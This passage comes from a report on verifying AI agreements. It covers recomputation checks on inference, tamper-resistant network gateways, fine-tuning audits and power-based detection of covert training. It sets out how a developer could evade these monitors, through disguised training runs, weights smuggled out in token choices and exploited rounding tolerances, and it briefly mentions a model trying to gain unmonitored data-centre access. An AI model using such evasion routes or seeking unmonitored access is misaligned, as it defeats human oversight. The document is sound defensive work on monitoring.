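The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem when it checks that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes seven to ten days if it is already metal, one to three weeks if it is in a pure compound, and one to three months if it is in spent fuel. Low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months because it needs further enrichment.

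The agency therefore aims to detect a diversion within a month for fresh material that could go directly into a weapon, within three months for material in spent fuel and within a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals don't always satisfy the timing condition, since a month is longer than the ten days that converting metal might take. The agency matches detection times to conversion times only roughly, and relies partly on the risk of discovery to deter states from trying.

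An AI regime could copy the IAEA's principle of checking most often where conversion is fastest, but it would have trouble copying the timetable. The chemistry of plutonium doesn't change, so the IAEA can use the same conversion times for decades. A model's conversion time depends on how many chips the owner has and how good the training methods are, so an estimate could be badly wrong within months.

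Accounting also works differently for models than for nuclear material. If a state diverts eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb, its stores are eight kilograms short. A company that copies a model still has the original, so inspectors will find nothing missing. No comparable threshold has been agreed for fine-tuning or research. A company can also use a model for research, then return it to serving customers before the next inspection with its weights unchanged.

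Chips resemble nuclear material more than models do. They are hard to make, inspectors can count them, and a chip moved to a secret site is missing from its declared one. So an AI agency could reasonably set short detection times for missing chips and for large clusters, and longer ones for small clusters. It would still need another way to find out what the remaining chips were doing.

### Events that should reopen a certificate

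Some changes ought to prompt a new review whenever they happen. The simplest trigger is a change in the weights, but developers update their products too often for a full review each time to be practical. Inspectors could run a short set of tests after every update and do a full review once training since the last certificate passed, say, 1 per cent of the computation used for pre-training. For the imagined company, that is 9 × 10²² operations. Its reinforcement learning would exceed this limit, but it could fine-tune on 100 million tokens about 1,500 times and stay below it. The limit would have to apply to the total, or the company could avoid a full review by dividing a large run into small ones.

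A computation limit would miss most distillation and all improvements to scaffolds. Regular tests with the best scaffold available could detect some of these changes. A rise of five points on Epoch AI's index, or roughly a doubling of task length, might be a suitable trigger. The publication of a scaffold as effective as Schema was for GPT-5.6 Sol might be another.

Changes in how a model is used need their own triggers for review. A company could be required to notify inspectors before it first let a model start experiments or edit training code, and again if research took a larger share of its chips than it had declared. The AI Futures Project thinks companies may need contingency plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for a model caught trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. Either event would also justify a new review. Stolen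 weights, missing chips and broken monitoring equipment would too, because each makes it harder to trust the earlier inspection's findings.

Inspectors could detect a new fingerprint, a missing chip or a published scaffold themselves. But they would usually depend on the company to tell them about new permissions or a surprising test result, and a company planning to cheat would not report them. A certificate that expired after three months would limit how long the company could benefit from keeping quiet.

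The safest rule would be for the company to keep using the approved version until inspectors had cleared the new one. The company would then have a reason to help them finish quickly, and the inspectors wouldn't have to catch a conversion already under way before it was complete. But reviews would have to be much faster than they are now. If each took eleven weeks, a company that produced a new version every month would always have two or three waiting.

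## How can an inspector check that the model being run is the certified one?

If a company must keep running the approved version until inspectors clear the next one, the inspectors need a way to tell which version it is running. They could compare the fingerprint of a model file on the company's disks with the one in their records, but the chips might be running a different model. A better check would confirm that the chips' answers came from the certified weights, without showing the inspectors those weights or the customers' conversations.

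Most designs check this by recording what goes into and out of the data centre and then repeating a small random part of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes a complete system of this kind. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya invites engineers to point out mistakes in the draft.

### Following one request

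The company first commits to everything that shapes the model's answers (the weights, any adapter, the program that runs the model, and the scaffold) by giving the verifier only their hashes. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the verifier can detect tampering, but harmless changes also cause a mismatch. For example, companies often round a model's weights to shorter numbers to make it run faster, and the rounded copy no longer matches the certified file. The company would have to commit to the copy it actually runs, and inspectors would have to check that this copy came from the certified one.

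Suppose a customer then asks the imagined company's model for help with a spreadsheet. The request enters a group of servers through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, hashes the data in both directions without interpreting it and sends the verifier only the hashes. A splitter in the cable gives the company the same hashes, which it recomputes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else. The company keeps the traffic and a manifest listing what each stretch of hashes covers, such as the answer to a particular request.

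Days or months later, the verifier picks this stretch at random. The company must then load the original data, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation, into a small isolated cluster in its own building. The cluster hashes the data to confirm that it matches what the tap recorded, then reruns the request on the committed model and compares the new answer with the old one. At least three separate computers do this work, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and nothing leaves the cluster until they agree. If they find no mismatch, the verifier learns little more than that the chosen hashes passed.

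If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the company has failed the check. A different answer is harder to interpret, because the company may have run another model, recorded a setting wrongly or suffered a hardware fault. Cankaya's draft treats this as a serious problem but doesn't solve it. If the verifier lets the company blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the company can cheat with little risk, but treating every bug as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

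### How many requests to check

As with a training transcript, the verifier repeats only a sample. If it checks a fraction s of the recorded computations, and m of them are false, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^m

This formula has the same form as the one for repeated attempts at a problem, because each false record gives the verifier another chance to catch the company. It assumes that the company can't predict which records the verifier will pick, and that rerunning the computation in a false record always exposes it.

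*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites usage data from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. The average request there had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer. If the imagined company's 2,600 chips run at 10 per cent of their peak speed, they can handle about 19 million such requests a day. Suppose the company secretly uses an unapproved model for one request in a thousand, or 19,000 a day, and the verifier checks one request in 10,000. The chance of catching the company on the first day is 1 − 0.9999^19,000, or 85 per cent, and it rises to 98 per cent after two days.

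| False requests in a day | Chance of detection, checking 1 in 10,000 | Chance of detection, checking 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 19,000 | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

The 19,000 requests amount to 114 million tokens, which is what 11 of the automated researchers described earlier would use in a day, so quite sparse checks can expose a small research team running an altered model. The checks also need little computing. Repeating one request takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 12 seconds on an H100 at 10 per cent of its peak, so one chip could do the day's 1,900 checks in about six hours. But if the company cares about a single valuable computation, the verifier has only one chance in 10,000 of picking it.

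Cankaya calculates in a draft paper that after 3,000 checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false, however many records there are. At the imagined company, 0.1 per cent of the work occupies fewer than three chips. At a company with 200,000 chips, it would occupy 200, so a verifier who cares about the total amount of hidden work should check larger companies more often.

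All of these probabilities concern false records. If the company uses 2,000 agents running the certified weights to work on its next model, every record will be true and every check will succeed, because the checks show which model ran but not what it was used for. The draft calls the use of approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to defend against. To detect it, the isolated cluster would also need software that analyzes the text to assess what the work was for, which a later section discusses.

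### Why the same model gives slightly different answers

The check works only if the second run matches the first, but the two often differ slightly. AI chips round their results as they add, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

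A chip splits up a long sum differently depending on its design, its software and the number of requests it is handling together (the batch size), and this can change the result slightly. Occasionally the change is enough to make the model produce a different token, and the rest of the answer then diverges. If the verifier tolerates such differences, a dishonest company could exploit this, for example by hiding messages in the choice of tokens or adding an undeclared request to a batch.

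Cankaya found that this variation is mostly predictable. In tests with two common programs for running models on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the type of chip, the software and the batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as whole numbers, where one routine added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

A company therefore needs to record five things: the type of chip, the exact weights in the format it runs, how it divides the work among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the company has to record just one extra whole number per step. Alternatively, it can use software that gives the same result at every batch size. One version, from Thinking Machines Lab, reduced the amount of text a chip could process by about 20 per cent,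 though DeepSeek reports a minimal reduction for its own version.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the company. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one test, a block of the model processed 4,000 tokens, and the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. It did worse at imitating the H100 on some very short texts, which Nvidia's software processes with an unpublished routine. Checking 3,200 requests a day to a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three large server processors, or at least thirty if they also imitate the rounding.

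These results cover inference only. Training uses more of the routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose versions that don't. Qwen3-4B also uses all its weights for every token, unlike most leading models. Cankaya expects the imitation to work for those models too, because they need no new kinds of arithmetic, but hasn't yet shown it.

DiFR, a statistical method published by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, tests whether differences between answers are small enough to come from rounding. The verifier feeds the whole recorded answer through the model at once, which is faster than regenerating it token by token. The verifier can then compare a compressed summary of the model's internal values with the summary the company recorded. According to Cankaya's draft, this comparison can detect a change in the number format of the weights, or anything else that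 affects the results at least as much.

A statistical check on different hardware should catch a substituted model, but it could miss undeclared requests in a batch and perhaps some very light fine-tuning. When Cankaya repeated work from one generation of chip on another, switching between two 4-bit formats produced differences 21 to 27 times as large as those caused by the chips themselves, while changing the batch size produced differences no larger than the chips did. Exact recomputation would catch any change that affected the numbers.

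### Recording traffic with a device neither side trusts

The network taps have to satisfy both the company, which fears that the verifier's device will leak its secrets, and the verifier, which fears that the company will send information past the device undetected. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway in which no chip has to be trusted by both sides. The gateway sits at the edge of the data centre, just inside the point where the company decrypts incoming traffic.

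Data travels in packets, each with a header containing addresses and other settings. The sender can choose some of these settings freely and could use them to hide a message, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers that neither side controls. To produce these, each side commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the pauses between them can't carry a message. Finally, it hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier. Splitters made of fused glass fibre let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, and they are much easier to inspect than a chip.

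The hashes could reveal the tokens being sent. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens together, or computing each hash over many packets.

Storing the traffic is affordable. In a worst case with 100,000 chips, the company would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate assumes a very wasteful format in which every token is sent in its own 200-byte wrapper.

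The design needs other measures to find hidden chips elsewhere, repeat the recorded computations and check whether they were allowed. It also depends on guards and sensors to stop the company from sending data out by radio or through power cables, and it doesn't limit secret messages coming in. A company could still do hidden work inside the building, but the gateway would make it hard to get the results out.

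The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. If the verifier has to allow for rounding, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the company could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The imagined company's model writes about 11 billion tokens of answers a day, which could carry 140 megabytes of hidden data. At that rate, smuggling out 100 gigabytes of weights would take about two years, but an adapter with 320 million numbers, at two bytes each, would take less than five days. A report on a successful experiment could be sent out in seconds. This is a good reason to prefer exact recomputation, which would remove most of the tolerance that the company could exploit.

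### Limits too small for training

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a check that doesn't require the verifier to see the weights or code. It sets limits that inference can meet but the training of a leading model cannot. The work must be compartmentalized, meaning that it divides into separate computations that each take in and send out little data and use little computing power. The company fixes a package of weights and code in advance. When the verifier challenges a recorded output, the company has to reproduce it from that package and the recorded input, within the limits.

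For the imagined model, a very long request of a million tokens contains about 2 megabytes of text and takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Pre-training used 15 million times as much data and 45 million times as much computation. The company could try to divide a training run into permitted pieces, but each piece would have to start from the weights the previous piece produced, which aren't in the fixed package. Those weights and the extra numbers that training stores for each one would take up at least a terabyte, or half a million times the size of the long request.

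Reuter and colleagues argue that even specially designed training methods couldn't pass their checks if the company were training a frontier model. Small changes to an existing model leave much less margin. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes only 100 times as much data and 300 times as much computation as the million-token request, and a customer who uploads an hour of video may well send more data than the fine-tuning uses. The verifier would have to set the limits carefully, perhaps with different ones for text and video. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because so much of it is inference.

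### Cost and secrecy

Recomputation on hardware the verifier trusts gives strong evidence, but it requires the verifier's computer to handle the company's weights and its customers' conversations. Even a few leaked bits could matter, so Cankaya's draft puts the computer in an isolated cluster and limits what can leave. A computer rigged to leak data could still send out one bit each time it reported a false fault, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults.

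If the company repeats the work on its own hardware, the verifier's equipment doesn't have to handle the secrets. The verifier then learns that a fixed package produced the outputs within the limits, but still needs separate proof that the package contains the certified weights. The draft also describes a mixed arrangement, in which a small computer that the verifier trusts sends the inputs to fast, untrusted chips. The small computer withholds the recorded answers, so the chips can't simply return them.

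A zero-knowledge proof would give the verifier the stronger evidence without exposing the weights. It is a mathematical proof that a statement about hidden data is true, in this case that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given request. Most current systems do, however, reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers.

| Method | Computation for one check | What the verifier's equipment handles | What a pass shows |
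|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation on hardware the verifier trusts | About the same as the original request, or at least ten times as much when imitating other chips | Weights, code and conversations, in an isolated cluster | The committed model produced the answer |
| Recomputation on the company's hardware | About the same as the original request | Hashes and the sizes of computations | A fixed package produced the answer within the limits |
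| Zero-knowledge proof | Thousands of times the original request | Hashes, the proof and usually the architecture | The committed model produced the answer |

The estimate of thousands comes from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For example, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters.

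Sampling makes even this burden manageable, because the company only has to produce proofs for the requests that the verifier picks. According to Cankaya's draft, a company with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model of that size. If they all succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests were false.

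The imagined company has a larger model and far fewer chips. In the zkLLM tests, proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If proving time also grows in proportion to the length of the request, one proof for the imagined model would take about 1.8 hours. Setting aside 26 chips, or 1 per cent of the cluster, would produce about 340 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.9 per cent. A month of proofs would lower that limit to 0.03 per cent. But the proofs use whole numbers, while the chips use rounded decimals, so the results won't match exactly. Reproducing the chips' rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

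Some schemes need much less computation but suit this purpose less well. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) has the company commit to the model's intermediate values and later reveal proofs about a few that the verifier selects. With LLaMA2, an older open model, this added 0.97 per cent to the company's inference time, and the verifier's part took 0.12 per cent as long as the inference. However, a trusted party has to set the system up, and the verifier receives the model itself, so the scheme suits a customer using an open model better than it suits a rival government.

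Another option is the trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that can sign a statement about which program it is running. Chip makers already offer these, but a government may not trust a statement signed by a rival country's chip. The largest cloud companies also don't offer them where they would be most useful for this check. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that customers who use models through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock can't ask for inference inside such an environment.

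### Checking permitted fine-tuning

Inspectors also need a way to approve changes, or every product update will look like a violation. Suppose they have allowed the imagined company to fine-tune its model on a particular set of 100,000 examples. The new weights have a new hash, and the inspectors want to know that only this training produced them.

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE for a similar problem, in which a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model that the customer isn't allowed to see. The hash of the original model is public, and the customer supplies the examples and settings. AFTUNE divides the training into a grid of blocks, each covering, for instance, four layers of the model over eight training steps. During training, the cloud company saves the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. The values leaving one block enter the next, so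 the blocks form a continuous record from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. The customer later picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment repeats them and compares the results with the saved values, allowing for rounding differences.

Recording added 11 to 28 per cent to the training time of Qwen3-14B and 18 to 36 per cent to that of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. Qwen needed at least 179 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 examples; at the same rate, 100,000 examples would need nearly 9 terabytes. Checking one Qwen block took half a minute to two minutes. Running all the training inside a trusted execution environment took about 30 times as long, even for a small image model.

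The chance of detection depends heavily on how the cloud company cheats. Jin and colleagues calculate that if the company skipped half of the training steps, checking 5 per cent of the blocks would expose it 99.3 per cent of the time. If it replaced a tenth of the examples, checking 20 per cent of the blocks at random would catch it only 36 per cent of the time. Checking 10 per cent of the blocks where the examples enter the model would raise the detection rate to 98 per cent.

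Inspectors would probably worry most about weights trained elsewhere. If the company swapped in an entirely different model at one step, checking 20 per cent of the blocks would reveal it 87 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent with smaller blocks. If it altered only a tenth of the weights, checking half of all the blocks would reveal it 50 to 75 per cent of the time. For a serious agreement, inspectors might have to check every block.

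AFTUNE can also check inference, but rounding errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, are large enough to hide a harmful change. Jin and colleagues recommend using 32 bits instead. An inspectorate would also have to extend AFTUNE to reinforcement learning, by checking the model's attempts as inference before checking the training that used them. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that zero-knowledge proofs could eventually cover the training of leading models too.

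Once the blocks pass, the inspectors can add the new hash to their file. They then know how the company made the new weights, but they still have to test what the new model can do.

### The pilots

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written in the summer of 2026, describes two pilots that test parts of this on real servers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building one that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and is also working on packet hashing and other components. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan for Lucid's pilot and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo gives no results from either pilot.

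Independent tests like Lucid's would be especially valuable because Cankaya and a few collaborators wrote so much of the published design work. Nobody has built their gateway yet, although stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration. They think scaling it up would mostly mean adding more of the same hardware, and that the main difficulty would then be guarding the building.

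## How can an inspector tell whether servers declared for inference are also training?

Recomputation checks only the work that a company has recorded. If a server answers customers in the morning and trains a model in the afternoon, and the company records only the morning's work, every check will pass. To rule this out, an inspector needs evidence of what the server did all day. Researchers have mostly looked for this evidence in electricity use, memory use and network traffic, because training uses the same chips as inference but in different ways.

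### What training does that inference does not

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each weight to reduce the errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, the software changes the weights. Inference also uses a forward pass, but has no backward pass or optimiser update.

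The backward pass produces a gradient, a list with one correction for every weight. In a large run, groups of servers work on different text and have to combine their gradients before any of them can continue. At two bytes per correction, the imagined model's gradient is at least 200 gigabytes, while a typical answer to a customer is a kilobyte or two.

Training also needs more memory than inference. A common training method stores each weight, its correction and running averages of earlier corrections, which together take about 16 bytes per weight. Inference needs two bytes or fewer per weight. A model with 100 billion weights would therefore need about 1.6 terabytes for training and at most 200 gigabytes for inference. But software for serving customers often fills the spare memory with the text it is processing, so an inspector can't conclude much from full memory alone.

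Training and inference also differ in their power use. In large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time and then all exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about a second, in which power drops by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. Ordinary inference has no such regular cycle, because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

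Some of these signs are hard to observe. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that chips exchange gradients over a data centre's internal network, which nobody outside can see. Scher and Thiergart doubt that even an inspector with inside access could learn much from traffic within a single server, because developers also divide large models among several chips for inference. They suggest watching the direction of the traffic. If some chips hold a model's early layers and others the later ones, the forward pass sends data one way and, in training, the backward pass sends data back. Enforcing one-way traffic would probably require custom network equipment, and they think it is unclear how easily a company could get around it.

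### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

These differences are much less useful for reinforcement learning, because the model spends so much of the run generating attempts. In the slower estimate given earlier, the imagined company used 100 chips for 65 days, and 57 per cent of the chip time went on generating attempts. The company could so assign 57 chips to that task and 43 to updating the weights. The 57 chips would never perform a backward pass, so even a perfectly accurate monitor would classify them as running inference.

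An inspector could still detect the training in two ways. A monitor could spot the backward passes on the other 43 chips, if it covers the place where those chips are. The 57 chips also have to load new weights after each update, so recomputation would show that their answers no longer came from the certified model.

Neither would help if the company only generated attempts with the certified model and saved them to train on later, because the chips would be running an approved model and would not be training. To prevent this, an agreement would have to restrict what companies do with a model's output, and inspectors cannot check that by measuring the chips.

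### Programs that recognise training

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training. Several such studies have since appeared, using different instruments.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already record, including power, temperature and memory use. Reading them once a second doesn't slow the chip or reveal any text or weights. They tested 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 non-AI jobs (16 according to a table in the paper), such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200.

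They then trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, to separate training from everything else. It correctly classified 98.2 per cent of 30-second stretches of data. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training.

Rahman and Tajdari disguised more than half of the training jobs. Over five rounds, they devised new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. It detected every disguise it had trained on. It averaged 92.2 per cent on kinds it had not trained on, but only 43 per cent on the hardest. It did better when several chips trained together, detecting at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised runs. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but the biggest tests used only eight.

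The greater weakness is that the company controls the software that delivers the readings to the inspector. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware prevents the owner from altering the readings or substituting old ones. Chips with those protections don't yet exist.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimiser update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the chip mostly moves data during the update and briefly draws less power.

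They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The retrained classifier caught at least 99 per cent of three kinds and 48 to 88 per cent of the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the optimiser update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so a new disguise might need another rule.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether a single meter on a whole building's power supply could detect training, which would avoid having to install and guard a probe on every chip. Their program follows the one-second beat as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the most effective disguise they tried, a full day of monitoring caught 87 per cent of runs and wrongly flagged 0.1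 per cent of honest facilities. In a small test, a model trained with that disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to learn as much.

These results are promising but come entirely from simulated data, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. The simulated inference has weaker support than the simulated training, because Kimpson and colleagues had to design it themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. This could matter for false alarms, because the program detects any regular beat, and servers that only read prompts or work through a large batch of stored requests may also have one.

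### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

A classifier has to recognise training in all its forms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a program that records a company's declared work and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of training.

Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. On the test day, he hid short episodes of training among the inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he could score, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

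The false-alarm result is weaker than it sounds, because the chip ran inference for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The one false alarm came while the chip was idle, but half an hour of inference with no alarms is still compatible with a true rate of about six false alarms an hour. The model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, and a company serving many models would have far more kinds of declared work to record.

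An alarm from this monitor also means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, whereas a classifier's alarm means that the chip seems to be training. When Kimpson ran undeclared test programs that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Those alarms are correct under an agreement that requires companies to declare everything, but they would waste a lot of inspectors' time under one that only forbids training.

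The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of work, the monitor will usually raise alarms whenever the chip does it, so they will notice the mistake. But if the recordings include some training, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. They would also have to record over several days, because a monitor based on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. From time to time, they would need to run some training on purpose to check that the monitor still detects it.

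### False alarms across 5,000 servers

An error rate of 3 per cent may be acceptable in an experiment where most of the recordings are of training, but it is much less acceptable in a data centre where almost no servers are training. Suppose a company declares all 5,000 of its eight-chip servers for inference but secretly uses ten of them for training. The table applies Rahman and Tajdari's rates to each server, and then the rates from Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test, assuming that test works equally well on single servers.

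| Test | False alarms a day | Training servers found |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-second check of each server | 153 | 10 |
| A 30-second check of each server, repeated all day | 440,000 | 10 |
| One day-long test of each server | 5 | 9 |

With one short check of each server, only 6 per cent of the alarms are correct. Repeating the check all day produces more alarms than anyone could investigate, although many would probably come from the same few servers doing unusual but innocent work. The day-long test is far better because it accumulates evidence, but an honest company would still face five false accusations a day, about 1,800 a year. Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours would produce about 13,600 alarms a day if each server had one such monitor.

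Using fewer meters would reduce false alarms. With the same 0.1 per cent rate, a single meter for the whole site would give a false alarm about once in three years. But ten training servers out of 5,000 would use only 0.2 per cent of the site's power, and the simulations didn't test hidden runs that used less than a fifth of the metered power. A compromise would be one meter for every 50 servers. There would then be a false alarm somewhere on the site about every ten days, and ten training servers in the same group would use a fifth of its power.

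How inspectors respond to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn its typical false alarms. The two sides would then agree on a series of steps that disclose progressively more and always end by attributing the alarm to a fault or to cheating. Nobody has written such a procedure, and a company would want to see one before letting inspectors' equipment flag its servers.

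### Adding up the computation

Inspectors could also try to show that the servers had no capacity left for anything undeclared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The company declares its work, and inspectors confirm a sample of it by recomputing it, then compare the declared total with what the installed chips should have been able to do.

The imagined company's 2,600 chips can handle about 19 million typical requests a day if they run at 10 per cent of their peak speed. If the company's records contain only 15 million, about a fifth of that capacity, equivalent to more than 500 chips, is unaccounted for. The reason may be innocent, such as low demand overnight, but the company would have to show that the chips were idle. A power meter could help confirm this.

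It is hard to know how much work the chips should have been able to do. If better software would let them run at 12 per cent of their peak, a company that declared all 19 million requests could still have a sixth of its capacity to spare, equivalent to some 430 chips. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Someone has to estimate how efficiently a given workload could run on a given cluster, and how much power it would draw.

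Every operation uses some energy, so a power meter might reveal hidden training. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't exclude, divided by the most that the chip could do in the same time using the declared number format. If β is 1, the reading can't exclude a full chip's worth of hidden computation.

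The amount is large because the energy needed for an operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, declared work in a common 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending on the numbers involved. The power that the chip uses for everything except calculation also varied, by about 41 watts. An inspector has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, so

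hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The lowest-energy operation measured used about half a picojoule. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Under both limits, the worst case occurs when declared work fills 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, where β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

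This is an upper limit, and it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. In an actual demonstration on the hardware, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two. Further knowledge or assumptions bring the limit down:

| What the inspector knows or assumes, in addition to the rows above | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| Power use, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
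| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations take at least as much energy as those in two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The second row applies only if the inspector knows how fast the chip's clock was running, and no method for finding this out is ready to use. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, repeating the work barely helps and β stays at about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what a cheat would want to run. All the measurements come from A100s tested one at a time, and nobody has worked out the limit for a whole facility.

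If even the lowest figure, 5.9 per cent, applied to the imagined company's cluster, it would be equivalent to about 150 chips at full speed, enough to complete the company's entire run of reinforcement learning in ten days. Power readings seem better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much work it is doing.

### Limits on traffic between servers

Inspectors could slow training down instead of trying to recognise it. A large training run has to move gradients between groups of servers, while a group that holds a complete copy of a model can answer customers without exchanging anything with other groups. Networking equipment could enforce a limit on traffic between groups, an option that Cankaya and colleagues credit to Scher and Thiergart.

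A single fast data-centre link carries 400 gigabits a second, so it could move the imagined model's 200-gigabyte gradient in four seconds. The same transfer would take about a minute at 25 gigabits a second, the limit above which MIRI's draft treaty counts connected machines as one cluster. But some training methods don't exchange gradients at every step. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their progress only occasionally. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a limit of 25 gigabits a second would barely constrain training with such methods, except for the smallest groups.

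A much lower limit might work, because text takes up little space. The imagined company's requests and answers total about 230 gigabytes a day, an average of 21 megabits a second for the whole cluster. At that rate, moving one gradient would take 21 hours. The company would need more than the average for busy periods, and a lot more for images and video, but a limit that allowed for both could still be well below 25 gigabits a second. Such a limit would also delay reinforcement learning, because the servers that generate attempts need a fresh copy of the weights after each update.

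No limit of this kind would apply to fine-tuning that fits inside one group. Developers would also have a reason to invent training methods that exchange even less data, so the limit would need regular review.

### Wiping the memory

A training run has to store its progress as it goes. If inspectors could make a company erase all the memory in a group of servers and then load only approved software and weights, any hidden run there would have to start over, unless the company had first copied its progress elsewhere. That copy would be a terabyte or more, so the network taps described earlier ought to detect it leaving the building.

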